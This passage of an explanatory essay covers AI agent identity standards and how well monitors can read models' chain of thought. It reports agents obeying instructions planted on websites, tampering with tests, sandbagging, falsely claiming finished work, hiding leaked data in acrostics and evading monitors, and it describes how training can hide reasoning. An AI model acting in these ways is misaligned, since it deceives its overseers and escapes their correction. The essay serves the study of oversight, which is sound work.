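*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, proposes a way for websites to identify agents without a prior relationship with their operators. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. The agent adds three headers to each request, containing the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key. The website fetches the key, checks the signature and keeps the key for later requests.

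Websites currently recognise automated visitors mostly by their network address or by a line of text the program sends to identify itself. Anyone can copy that line, and a network address at a cloud company may belong to a different customer next month.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request, and the draft explicitly excludes delegation. The storage company could recognise Monday's visitor when it came back on Wednesday, but it wouldn't learn that the manager had sent it.

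The signature covers at least the name of the website and the agent's own address. If it covers only those, anyone who gets hold of the request can reuse the signature on a different request to the same website until it expires, and the draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. (Web traffic is normally encrypted, so this would take access to one end or to a machine in between.) The optional extras don't cover the body of the request either, where a payment's amount and account number would normally be. To protect those, the agent has to add a fingerprint of the body and sign that too. Meunier and Major don't require this, because most automated traffic only fetches pages and the fingerprint would slow down agents that send large amounts of data. That seems fine for browsing, but a bank should require the fingerprint.

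### What the agent protocols carry

Agents do much of their communication through two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects them to one another.

Neither MCP nor A2A has its own identity system. Booth and colleagues note that MCP relies on OAuth and OpenID Connect for authentication and for delegating rights. Using them was optional in the 2025 versions of MCP. The connecting program also supplied its own name and version, which the protocol did not verify. An A2A agent publishes a card with its name, provider, skills and accepted login methods, which is much less information than Chan and colleagues had in mind. Its messages carry IDs for the task and the conversation, so the firm and the supplier could both cite the same bargaining session. A2A relies on ordinary web logins,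 outside the messages, to establish who is sending them and on whose behalf.

Trace Context, a general web standard, can help trace activity across companies. It defines a header with a 32-digit trace ID and a 16-digit number for the operation that made the call. If the firm sends this header when it opens the contract, the storage company can log the trace ID, so both companies' records share it. A2A's documentation recommended the header in 2025, but neither protocol made it compulsory. Recipients also have a reason to ignore it, because strangers could send trace IDs that clutter or confuse their logs. A reasonable compromise is for the storage company to use its own trace ID and save the firm's next to it. Both protocols change often, so these details depend on the version.

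### One payment, step by step

In the original purchase, the agent itself paid the bank. Suppose the firm now has a sub-agent for payments, and everything works as intended.

1. The manager, who may spend up to £50,000, signs in and assigns the purchase. The identity server issues the purchasing agent a token with both their names and a £10,000 limit. The harness starts a trace.
2. The purchasing agent asks for a token for the payment sub-agent. The server issues one that allows a single payment to this supplier, of up to £8,160, within ten minutes. It lists the sub-agent as the current actor and the purchasing agent as the previous one.
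3. The sub-agent sends the bank a payment order with the token and the trace ID, and signs the whole request, including a fingerprint of the body.
4. The bank checks the signatures, the time and the limit. It pays, and it saves the names and the trace ID next to its own payment reference. The harness copies that reference into the firm's log.

Either company can now use its own number to find the other's record, but a failure at any of these steps can break the link.

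The most common break is probably at the start, when someone gives the agent a password. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, wrote that an agent using a person's credentials becomes indistinguishable from that person in every audit log. If the agent does something unauthorised, investigators can't determine which of them was responsible. Members of the group reported seeing this at private equity firms, with AI assistants that log into email and document systems. A milder version happens when all of a firm's agents share one key, which, as Thakker points out, makes them look identical in the logs. The bank's record of "key number 4" is useful only if a single agent uses that key.

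A long task, such as a purchase that takes three days, will outlast any short-lived token. The usual fix is a refresh token, which the agent can trade for new tokens, but Thakker says this is effectively a long-lived secret. It is safer for a separate program, called a proxy, to hold the credentials and attach them to each request, so the agent never has them.

The trace ID can disappear without anybody noticing. If a network gateway between the firm and the bank strips out headers it doesn't recognise, the payment still goes through, but the trace ID field in the bank's log is empty. An investigator can still join the records using the payment reference, if the harness saved it. For an action that returns no reference, such as reading a web page, the investigator has to match the records by time.

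Some agents never enter the chain. Suppose an employee gets impatient with the approval process, downloads a freely available model and runs a purchasing agent on a laptop at home, using their own bank login. The firm controls no identity server, trace or log for this agent. To the bank, it looks like a known customer signed in and paid a supplier.

Even an unbroken chain wouldn't have caught the mistake in the original purchase, because the manager wanted to pay after delivery and none of the four steps mentions delivery. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov raised the similar concern that an agent can show it has authenticated with a valid passkey when nobody has verified its specific intent. The manager's firm could have the identity server issue a token only after the warehouse has booked in the goods,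 but somebody would have to think of such conditions in advance for every instruction that matters.

### The state of the standards

NIST published its concept paper in February 2026. The agency also has a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the initiative is meant to promote industry-led standards, support open-source protocols and advance research on agent security and identity.

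The concept paper consists mostly of questions about what information an agent's identity should include, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link an agent's actions to a human authorisation. It limits the first project to agents inside organisations and sets aside "external agents from untrusted sources". In the example, the project would cover the purchasing agent and its sub-agents but perhaps not the supplier's agent.

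More than 600 responses came in. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference that standards are normally much more mature by the time his centre starts this kind of work. He also said respondents were divided, with more in favour of extending existing standards than building new ones. NIST has since added consumer uses to the project.

NIST published ten design tenets on 27 October 2026. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they say each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. It intends to publish a practice guide with worked examples, but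 the project that would demonstrate them was still "planned" in the abstract of Galluzzo's 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, as PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported.

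The IETF has a more concrete text but a narrower aim. Its Web Bot Auth working group took over Meunier and Major's proposal, an individual submission until August 2026. The September version is the group's first draft of the proposal. It expires in March 2027 and may change a lot before it becomes a standard. Another IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a common format for describing the agents that sign requests.

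So a firm can build the first two steps of the payment with existing standards. Getting a bank to accept and store the whole chain still takes a private agreement with that bank.

### When no deployer cooperates

The methods described so far depend on a deployer who wants the agent to be identifiable. How much that matters varies across Reid and colleagues' three tiers. Inside one organisation, the firm can refuse to run any agent without an identity. On a marketplace with common rules, the operator can require members to use identifiers and save the same trace ID. On the open internet, nobody can impose either rule, so any protection has to come from public infrastructure and collective action. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that controls depend on.

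Chan and colleagues considered which other companies could help when a user runs an agent on a downloaded model, which leaves the agent without a deployer in the usual sense. A user might also build one agent out of several companies' systems, so that each company would see a part too small to seem worth monitoring.

A compute provider, which rents out computers, can notice a very large deployment from the resources it uses. The provider could then ask the customer what the machines are for and demand proof of identifiers or logs. This would help against someone who runs ten thousand agents. But a single purchasing agent on one rented server looks much like any other small customer, and the employee with the laptop has no compute provider.

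Service providers are better placed, because an agent has to use somebody's service to affect the world. A bank, for example, receives every payment order, whatever hardware the agent runs on, and can refuse orders from agents without an identifier from a deployer it trusts. But the agent can skip the interface meant for software and use the bank's ordinary website as a person would. The bank could respond with tests to tell humans from machines, or with identity checks for risky transactions. Chan and colleagues warn that agents might fake or steal identity documents, and that any such test has to keep working as agents improve. They expect many users to choose the software interface anyway because it is more convenient, which is plausible for honest users.

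### Lent, stolen and missing identifiers

Meunier and Major's protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. They accept that the agents people worry about most won't identify themselves, and nothing stops an operator from abandoning one address and setting up another.

Identifiers can still make bad agents easier to find, but only if nearly all honest agents use them. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests a day, of which ten are malicious and unsigned. If 99% of the honest requests are signed, about 110 requests are unsigned, few enough for the bank to review them all, and one in eleven is malicious. If only half the honest requests are signed, about 5,000 are unsigned and one in 500 is malicious, so a missing signature is only weak evidence that a request is malicious. This example assumes that attackers don't sign, but they can do so with a new address that costs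 almost nothing. The bank then needs to know the address's reputation, meaning how it has behaved in the past.

Credential theft is easier to limit. A thief can do little with a credential that expires in ten minutes, and even less with one that works only on the machine that requested it. If a proxy attaches the credential, the agent never holds it and can't leak it. Thakker states that none of these measures stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. A proxy that attaches credentials to any request the agent makes will also attach them to requests the hijacker makes through the agent.

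Lending a key is harder to detect. If the firm lets a friend's company use its key, the bank can't tell, because the signature is just as valid. But the bank still knows whom to hold responsible, and a firm that expects to answer for every payment made under its name has a good reason not to lend its key.

The more serious objection, to my mind the hardest one here to answer, is about power.

Chan and colleagues point out that if useful services reject agents without approved identifiers, users will feel strong pressure to choose agents from approved deployers. Those deployers might log far more than they need to, or offer no agents that work in a user's language. If there are only a few approved deployers, a fault at one could affect a large part of the economy.

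Chan and colleagues reply mainly by comparing agent identifiers to website certificates. Browsers once pushed website owners towards certificates that many had to pay for. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, now issues them free and automatically. Chan and colleagues suggest that a similar service could certify agent identifiers, with open-source tools for people who run their own agents. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. A softer option is to admit every agent but have courts consider missing identifiers when deciding who is liable for harm.

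The comparison with Let's Encrypt is limited. Let's Encrypt checks whether an applicant controls a web address, which a program can do in seconds. It is harder to automate a check of whether an agent's security tests were any good or whether its operator is honest. Meunier and Major avoid gatekeepers by letting anyone publish a key, but as a result a signature proves very little about the signer. For a bank to rely on an agent card, somebody has to vet the claims on it, and that person or organization can also turn people away.

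## How much a model's written reasoning reveals

The firm's log shows that the purchasing agent paid £8,160 before the parts arrived, and a good credential shows who authorised it to pay. Neither shows what the agent was trying to do. The best evidence for that is usually its chain of thought, but a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind its actions, so monitors can't rely on it completely.

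### Faithful or just monitorable

Faithfulness is how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. Monitorability is how accurately a given monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour from the information it receives. The monitor is usually a second language model, and the property might be whether the agent cheated on tests or relied on a hint.

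*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model doing long multiplication that doesn't write down 2 × 2 = 4 because it doesn't need to. The missing step means its reasoning isn't fully faithful, but a monitor that can fill in the step can still follow it. An earlier paper from the same OpenAI team, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), describes the opposite case, in which a model reasons faithfully in French but the monitor can't understand French and so gets no information from the reasoning.

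Complete faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for monitoring. It is also hard or impossible to measure, because nobody has an independent account of the model's computation to compare with its written reasoning. Monitorability is easier to measure, since researchers can set up tasks where they know what the agent did and check whether the monitor correctly identifies it.

Monitorability is usually enough for oversight. A firm can stop a payment to a fraudster if it is warned that the agent is about to make one, even without a record of every calculation in the network. But a monitorability score applies only to the property and monitor tested. A monitor that reliably spots cheating on software tests may not notice that the agent favours one supplier.

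### Why a model would write down what matters

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and about 40 co-authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper gives two reasons to expect useful information in a model's written reasoning: models sometimes need to think out loud, and they often do so even when they don't need to.

Models need to write out long reasoning because of how the transformer works, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer writes one token at a time. For each token, information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers, so the number of layers limits how many consecutive steps fit in one pass. A result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass. Any long enough chain of consecutive steps therefore has to go through the text,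 which works as the model's memory for intermediate results.

This argument shows that the information is in the text, but not that people can understand it, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and his co-authors expect this to be rare in current models, because models learn from human writing and mostly keep using words the way people do.

A model's habit of thinking out loud is less dependable than a need to do so, but it has already been useful for monitoring. Agents that fell for instructions planted on a website have written lines such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Obeying a planted instruction probably takes very little reasoning, so the agents may not have needed to write that. According to the paper, nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far came from models needing to write out their reasoning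 and how much came from habit.

The paper doesn't say how hard a task has to be before a model must write out its reasoning, and there can't be a single threshold because it depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports estimates for two models by the UK AI Security Institute, which made them answer competition mathematics problems immediately, without any reasoning. Under these conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of 3.6 minutes, and its successor GPT-6 Astra had a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes. Sol would therefore usually have needed to write to solve a problem that takes a person 15 minutes, but Astra often would not. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data.

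Even when a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may leave out an important influence on the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models difficult medical cases with and without particular facts about the patient. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the answer without it. Among the correct answers that met this condition, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

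These models couldn't have worked out the answer without writing the text, so they can't have written the text to justify an answer they already had. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need text for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in a single pass. Similarly, a purchasing agent might need to write out a comparison of twelve delivery schedules, and then choose a supplier because its name is familiar, without writing down that reason.

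They therefore distinguish four levels of need:

- Level 0: the model may not need the text at all.
- Level 1: it needs the text to reach the answer.
- Level 2: it needs the text to process the particular thing the monitor is looking for.
- Level 3: it has to spend a run of consecutive passes mainly on that thing.

They found failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. They hypothesize that monitoring becomes reliable at level 3 if the run is long enough and the model hasn't learned to control or garble its reasoning. An earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues, which found near-perfect monitorability, was very likely at level 3.

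The percentages come from four openly available models in the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and may not apply to the largest commercial ones. But the distinction seems right, and it limits what we can expect to catch by monitoring a model's reasoning. Planning to sabotage a system over several days should produce a lot of text about sabotage, whereas a model may favour one supplier or tell a one-line lie without writing anything about it in its reasoning.

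### Three kinds of test

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to measure how much a model's written reasoning reveals. It uses 13 evaluations with a total of 24 environments, according to OpenAI's accompanying article, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The evaluations fall into three types.

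An intervention test changes one thing in the agent's input and checks whether the monitor can detect the change's influence. For example, the agent answers a multiple-choice question, and researchers add a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option D. In a more realistic version, the agent diagnoses a patient, and the added line is the patient's guess. The researchers tell the monitor that the agent received the line even when it didn't, so that the monitor's instructions are the same whether or not the line was added.

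A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few valid ways. One problem is to calculate how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, must travel to cover 1,000 metres in its average lifetime. Experts listed three ways to solve it, all using the theory of relativity. An agent that answers correctly almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to identify which one from what the agent wrote.

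An outcome-property test checks for something the researchers can establish without reading the reasoning. In one such test, they give the agent a programming task that is meant to be impossible. If the automatic checks pass anyway, the agent must have tampered with them. In another, the agent gets an ordinary job and a secret instruction to sabotage something. The monitor sees the agent's work but not the instruction.

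Outcome-property tests come closest to measuring what a deployer wants to know, because most of them involve actual misbehaviour. Their weakness is that the labels can be wrong. If an "impossible" time limit turns out to be achievable, an honest solution is labelled as cheating. Guan and colleagues also found that monitors often flagged attempted sabotage that had failed, and these flags were counted as false alarms. They filtered out some of these cases.

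### The score

A monitor can miss bad behaviour or flag innocent behaviour. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often it flags cases that have the property it is looking for, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack the property. The score is TPR × TNR.

A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags nothing also scores 0. One that flags half of cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

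A more familiar measure is F1, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of flags that are correct. F1 doesn't count the honest runs that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose an agent cheats in 90 of 100 runs and the monitor flags all 100. The monitor's TPR is 1 and its precision is 0.9, so its F1 is high, about 0.95, even though it can't tell cheating from honest work.

F1 also depends on how often the agent misbehaves. Take a monitor with a TPR and TNR of 0.99. If half of the runs contain cheating, F1 is 0.99. If one run in a hundred does, half of the monitor's flags are wrong and F1 drops to 0.66. The monitor is just as good as before, and the only change is that the agent cheats less. Since models differ in how often they cheat, F1 would make the better-behaved ones look harder to monitor. The product is 0.98 in both cases. (Someone who has to answer the alarms should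 still care that half of them are false, and the product doesn't show that.)

Process tests have no clear negatives, because an agent can use the right theorem and still make an arithmetic mistake. The researchers therefore set the true negative rate to 1 and measure only the true positive rate.

Intervention tests need an extra step, because nobody can tell whether a particular answer was due to the hint. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 85% of the time with the hint and 25% of the time without it. Out of 100 runs with the hint, 85 give the hinted answer. Up to 25 of those might have happened anyway, so the hint accounts for at least 60. As a share of the hinted answers, that is

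(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 0.60 / 0.85 ≈ 0.71.

To get full marks for sensitivity, the monitor has to flag at least 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 50% of them gets 0.50 / 0.706 ≈ 0.71. (The two 0.71s are a coincidence.)

The score uses the geometric mean of two true negative rates. Suppose the monitor is right in 95% of the runs where the model saw the hint but chose another answer, and in 98% of the runs without a hint. The geometric mean is √(0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.965, so the final score is 0.708 × 0.965 ≈ 0.68. The two rates are calculated separately because runs without a hint are usually easier, and good results on them could otherwise hide poor results on the harder runs.

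This method can overstate how well a monitor performs. Suppose the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses among four options the other 20%. It then gives the hinted answer 80% + 5% = 85% of the time, as in the example, and the hint is responsible for 0.80 / 0.85 = 94% of those answers. A monitor that flags half of the hinted answers has caught at most 53% of the cases where the hint mattered, yet its sensitivity is 0.71, whichever half it flags. To check that monitors weren't scoring well by luck or by flagging every mention of the hint, Guan and colleagues wrote cases by hand in which the model mentions the hint without relying on it. Their monitors rarely flagged those cases.

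Random variation is another problem, because with 30 runs in each condition, a hint with no effect will often appear to have a small one. The original study included every question with an apparent positive effect. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 60% of the runs to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. The correction explained why one model's monitorability on a test for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, had appeared to drop during training. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had almost nothing to find.

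Other researchers now use versions of this score, but not always with the same cut-offs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) includes only interventions that change the output in at least 5% of instances, whereas Guan and colleagues report an intervention test only if at least 10% of its problems show an effect. A score of 0.7 in one paper may therefore not be equivalent to 0.7 in another. These tests also miss some influences. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an intervention as causing an outcome only if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it, which excludes a hint that shaped the reasoning but left the answer unchanged.

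### What the 2025 tests found

Guan and colleagues tested four OpenAI models: GPT-5 Thinking, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini. On the tasks without tools, they added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking. All of these models date from 2025, which is old for this field.

The main finding was that monitors shown only the chain of thought did much better than those shown only the tool calls, their results and the final answer. Monitors shown the full trajectory generally did best.

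Giving the monitor more information didn't always help, though. In a small number of OpenAI's own training runs, text in the agent's final response misled the monitor. The agent had probably written that text to mislead the model grading its answers.

Results also varied by task. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on a test of sycophancy, in which the model judges who was in the wrong in a personal story and may side with the user. In another test, the agent's tools were broken or necessary information was missing, and monitors missed cases in which the agent falsely claimed to have finished. That lie takes no planning, so the reasoning may contain no sign of it, and an outside record such as an access log is a better way to catch it.

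Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. This is convenient, because a deployer can often choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning.

Model size also affects how much the written reasoning reveals. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 100 and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the smaller model means using more compute at run time and accepting slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium one didn't fit the trend.

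Another option, which takes less compute, is to ask the agent about what it did. After the agent had answered, the researchers asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, and repeating the question helped further. Giving the monitor only the agent's reply helped less, because the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies. These results are preliminary, but the method is practical because a firm can use it only for suspicious cases.

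Stronger monitors did better, as did monitors that spent longer thinking. Extra thinking helped more when monitors could read the agent's chain of thought, which is encouraging for supervising strong agents with weaker models. But every monitor in the study was an OpenAI model, and these may be better at reading the style of other OpenAI models.

To check whether their tests could detect a loss of monitorability, the researchers also rewarded a model for uninformative reasoning, and its average score fell sharply. When they penalised another model only for mentioning three specific topics, just one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline, so an average could easily hide a narrow loss.

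### What later measurements say

The abstract of the conference version of *Monitoring Monitorability* still calls leading models "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable", but it no longer includes the 2025 claim that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability.

OpenAI ran an updated version of the tests on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. (The scores aren't comparable with those from 2025, because the monitor was now GPT-5.6 Sol and some of the tests had changed.)

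| What the monitor sees | 2025 models | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Much better than actions only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows as reasoning gets longer |
| Actions only | Usually the weakest | Higher |
| Full trajectory | Generally the best | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the drop in the reasoning-only score comes from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When the two models write equally long reasoning, the gap mostly closes on some tests but not others. For instance, when a patient's own guess shifts Astra's diagnosis, Astra tends to write an argument for the diagnosis that appears independent of the guess. Bürger and colleagues found something very similar in much smaller experiments.

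The improvement in the actions-only score is partly real. On two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint or the patient's opinion. On another, both models had leaked confidential figures in a conference report. Sol hid them subtly, for example in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. OpenAI admits that Astra scored better on this test because it was worse at hiding the leak.

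None of these tests involved an agent told to evade its monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to do so, Astra evaded monitoring more successfully than Sol. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style. Its reasoning is still generally understandable but contains more unclear phrases.

OpenAI calls the overall decline in reasoning-only monitorability substantial and says that if it continues, the company would soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring. It also reports that Astra misbehaves less than Sol in its alignment tests. This improvement doesn't make up for the decline in monitorability, because OpenAI relies partly on monitoring to find out whether its models misbehave.

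### Raw reasoning and summaries

The published scores are for raw reasoning, the text exactly as the model wrote it, which most customers of the big AI companies can't see. Guan and colleagues left out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because their APIs returned only summaries. OpenAI also gives customers summaries, but when the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra through the ordinary API, up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

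Suppose the purchasing agent writes, "The invoice says the supplier has a new bank account, so I'll use that one." A summary might read, "Preparing the payment to the supplier." That is accurate, but it omits the new bank account, the only detail that would have made a monitor suspicious. A firm that sees nothing alarming in the summary can't tell whether the full reasoning contained something alarming. A good monitoring score on raw reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how well a customer who sees only summaries can monitor the same model.

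Outside evaluators sometimes get more access to a model's reasoning, on terms the company sets. METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. Apollo Research, another evaluator, could see Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead.

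One safety argument for keeping raw reasoning private is that if users could read it, companies would face legal and reputational pressure to train models to write reasoning that looks harmless, which could make it less informative. Because of this risk, Korbak and his co-authors make no recommendation on whether users should see it. The argument is much weaker against giving the reasoning to an auditor, or to a business customer who needs to investigate a payment, than against showing it to the general public.

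The current arrangement splits the information needed for monitoring between the model company and the firm using the agent. The model company can read the raw reasoning but may not know that the parts haven't arrived. The firm knows that from its warehouse but sees only a summary of the reasoning. A firm that runs an openly available model on its own computers can have both the raw reasoning and the warehouse information, though it may have to accept a less capable agent.

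### Why not just keep the action log?

Operators reasonably object that reasoning text is no substitute for an execution record. The model writes the reasoning, so it can be wrong in the same ways as the agent's own reports of its work.

The objection is correct about establishing what happened, and actions alone are also enough to catch some serious misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, its tests indicate that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning.

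But an execution record often doesn't show whether an agent acted by mistake or deliberately. OpenAI gives the example of sandbagging. If a model does badly on safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it couldn't do better or chose not to. The same problem arises in ordinary business. Suppose Tuesday's summary had kept the manager's instruction to pay only after delivery, and the agent had still paid on Wednesday before the parts arrived. The log would show that the agent had the instruction and broke it, but might not show whether it did so deliberately.

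The chain of thought might then contain "the supplier's message says the parts have arrived", in which case the agent was misled and the firm should have it check deliveries with the warehouse. Or it might contain "the manager wants to wait, but paying today keeps the supplier happy", in which case the agent understood the instruction and overrode it, and the firm should probably take away its access to the bank. If the reasoning contains nothing about delivery, the firm still doesn't know why the agent paid, and the safest response is to have the bank hold every payment until the warehouse confirms the delivery.

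## Why written reasoning may become less informative

Gaps in agents' written reasoning may become more common. Models currently write down much of what a monitor needs because of how developers build and train them. Developers may change those methods for reasons unrelated to monitoring, such as cost.

### When rewards reach the text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the text of the high-scoring attempts, including the reasoning, more likely. If the grader sees only the result, an incriminating sentence in the reasoning does not lower the score.

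Written reasoning may become less informative if the grader also reads it during training. Suppose a purchasing agent scores 1 point when it pays early and averages 0.8 when it waits for delivery, because some purchases run out of time. To discourage early payment, the developer deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions overriding the manager's instruction to wait. The agent now scores 0.5 if it pays early and mentions the override, but still scores 1 if it pays early without mentioning it. If the model can make this decision without writing it out, training will tend to produce an agent that pays early and leaves no evidence of why.

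Hiding the reasoning from the grader prevents training from rewarding or penalizing it directly, but training on the answer may still change it. The same network produces both, so patterns it learns for one can carry over to the other.

### Less text for the same work

Every token of reasoning takes time and computing power, so developers have good reason to train models to write less. One way is to subtract a small penalty for length, say 0.01 points per 100 tokens. Suppose a good purchase earns 1 point, and the purchasing agent writes a 400-token comparison of delivery schedules that raises its chance of making one from 70% to 90%. The comparison adds 0.2 points on average and incurs a penalty of 0.04, so training keeps it. A 30-token remark that the manager would rather wait incurs a penalty of only 0.003 points, but it adds nothing to the score if the agent is going to pay anyway, so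 training will gradually remove it. A length penalty is therefore most likely to remove text that the model writes out of habit, which may be the text most useful to a monitor.

Better models can also need less written reasoning. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that models are better at reasoning without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Lowering perplexity is a basic aim of pretraining, so developers can make written reasoning less necessary just by improving their models in the usual way.

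### Opaque serial depth

Changes to a model's architecture could have a much larger effect. Researchers compare architectures by their opaque serial depth, the amount of sequential computation a model can do without writing anything readable.

"Sequential" matters because a network does most of its arithmetic in parallel. To add eight numbers, it can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one, which takes three rounds. Adding *n* numbers this way takes about log₂ *n* rounds. Planning is harder to do in parallel because later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones.

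Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the formal definition. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, each on at most two numbers. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, and the shallowest one of reasonable size sets the depth:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of the length of *P*).

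Their small worked example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each and one output. The first layer takes two steps, multiplying and then applying a simple function. The second takes four, because between those two steps it also adds four numbers in two rounds. The output takes three, so the depth is at most 9.

The researchers measure the longest path through a language model's computation that doesn't pass through human-readable output. The published figures are upper bounds because nobody can search every possible circuit for that computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens it is processing. At the model's maximum length, the bound is 11,662. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can do up to about 11.7 million sequential steps in total, but at most 11,662 between one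 readable token and the next.

Other designs remove some or all of those readable points.

| Design | What happens between readable outputs | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass through the layers | One pass |
| The same, with summaries, notes and messages to sub-agents in text | One pass through the layers | One pass |
| Looped transformer | Several passes through the same layers | One loop × number of loops |
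| Latent reasoning | The model feeds its internal state back in, instead of a word | One pass × number of hidden steps |
| Unreadable memory that the model can rewrite | Internal states carry over from one session to the next | No fixed limit |

If Gemma 3 27B replaced its 1,000 written tokens with 1,000 hidden steps, all 11.7 million sequential steps could be opaque. Looping, which runs the same layers more than once, is less drastic. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. The worry is that a developer can easily add more loops.

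The results depend heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma model drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. Engels, McDougall and colleagues calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) that the model's depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

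In work done at the research group Redwood Research, Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule to settle such cases before training starts. Roughly, an output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human media, and if developers haven't added new symbols or raw internal states to it or changed the model to treat it as another kind of data. The drawback is that the rule ignores what happens to the text later. If ordinary training turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, the rule still counts it as readable, so its depth stays the same.

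By this measure, ordinary growth adds little depth. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and context length *S*, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the width raises it by less than 5%, to 5,400. (These numbers aren't comparable with the earlier Gemma figures, because the two papers allow different elementary operations.) Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of openly available models has grown slowly over recent years, and that none of those that reason in text exceeds 17,000.

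Low depth is therefore only partly reassuring, because better models can do more within the same number of sequential steps, and some hidden influences, like those in Bürger and colleagues' medical cases, may need hardly any steps.

### What the experts dispute

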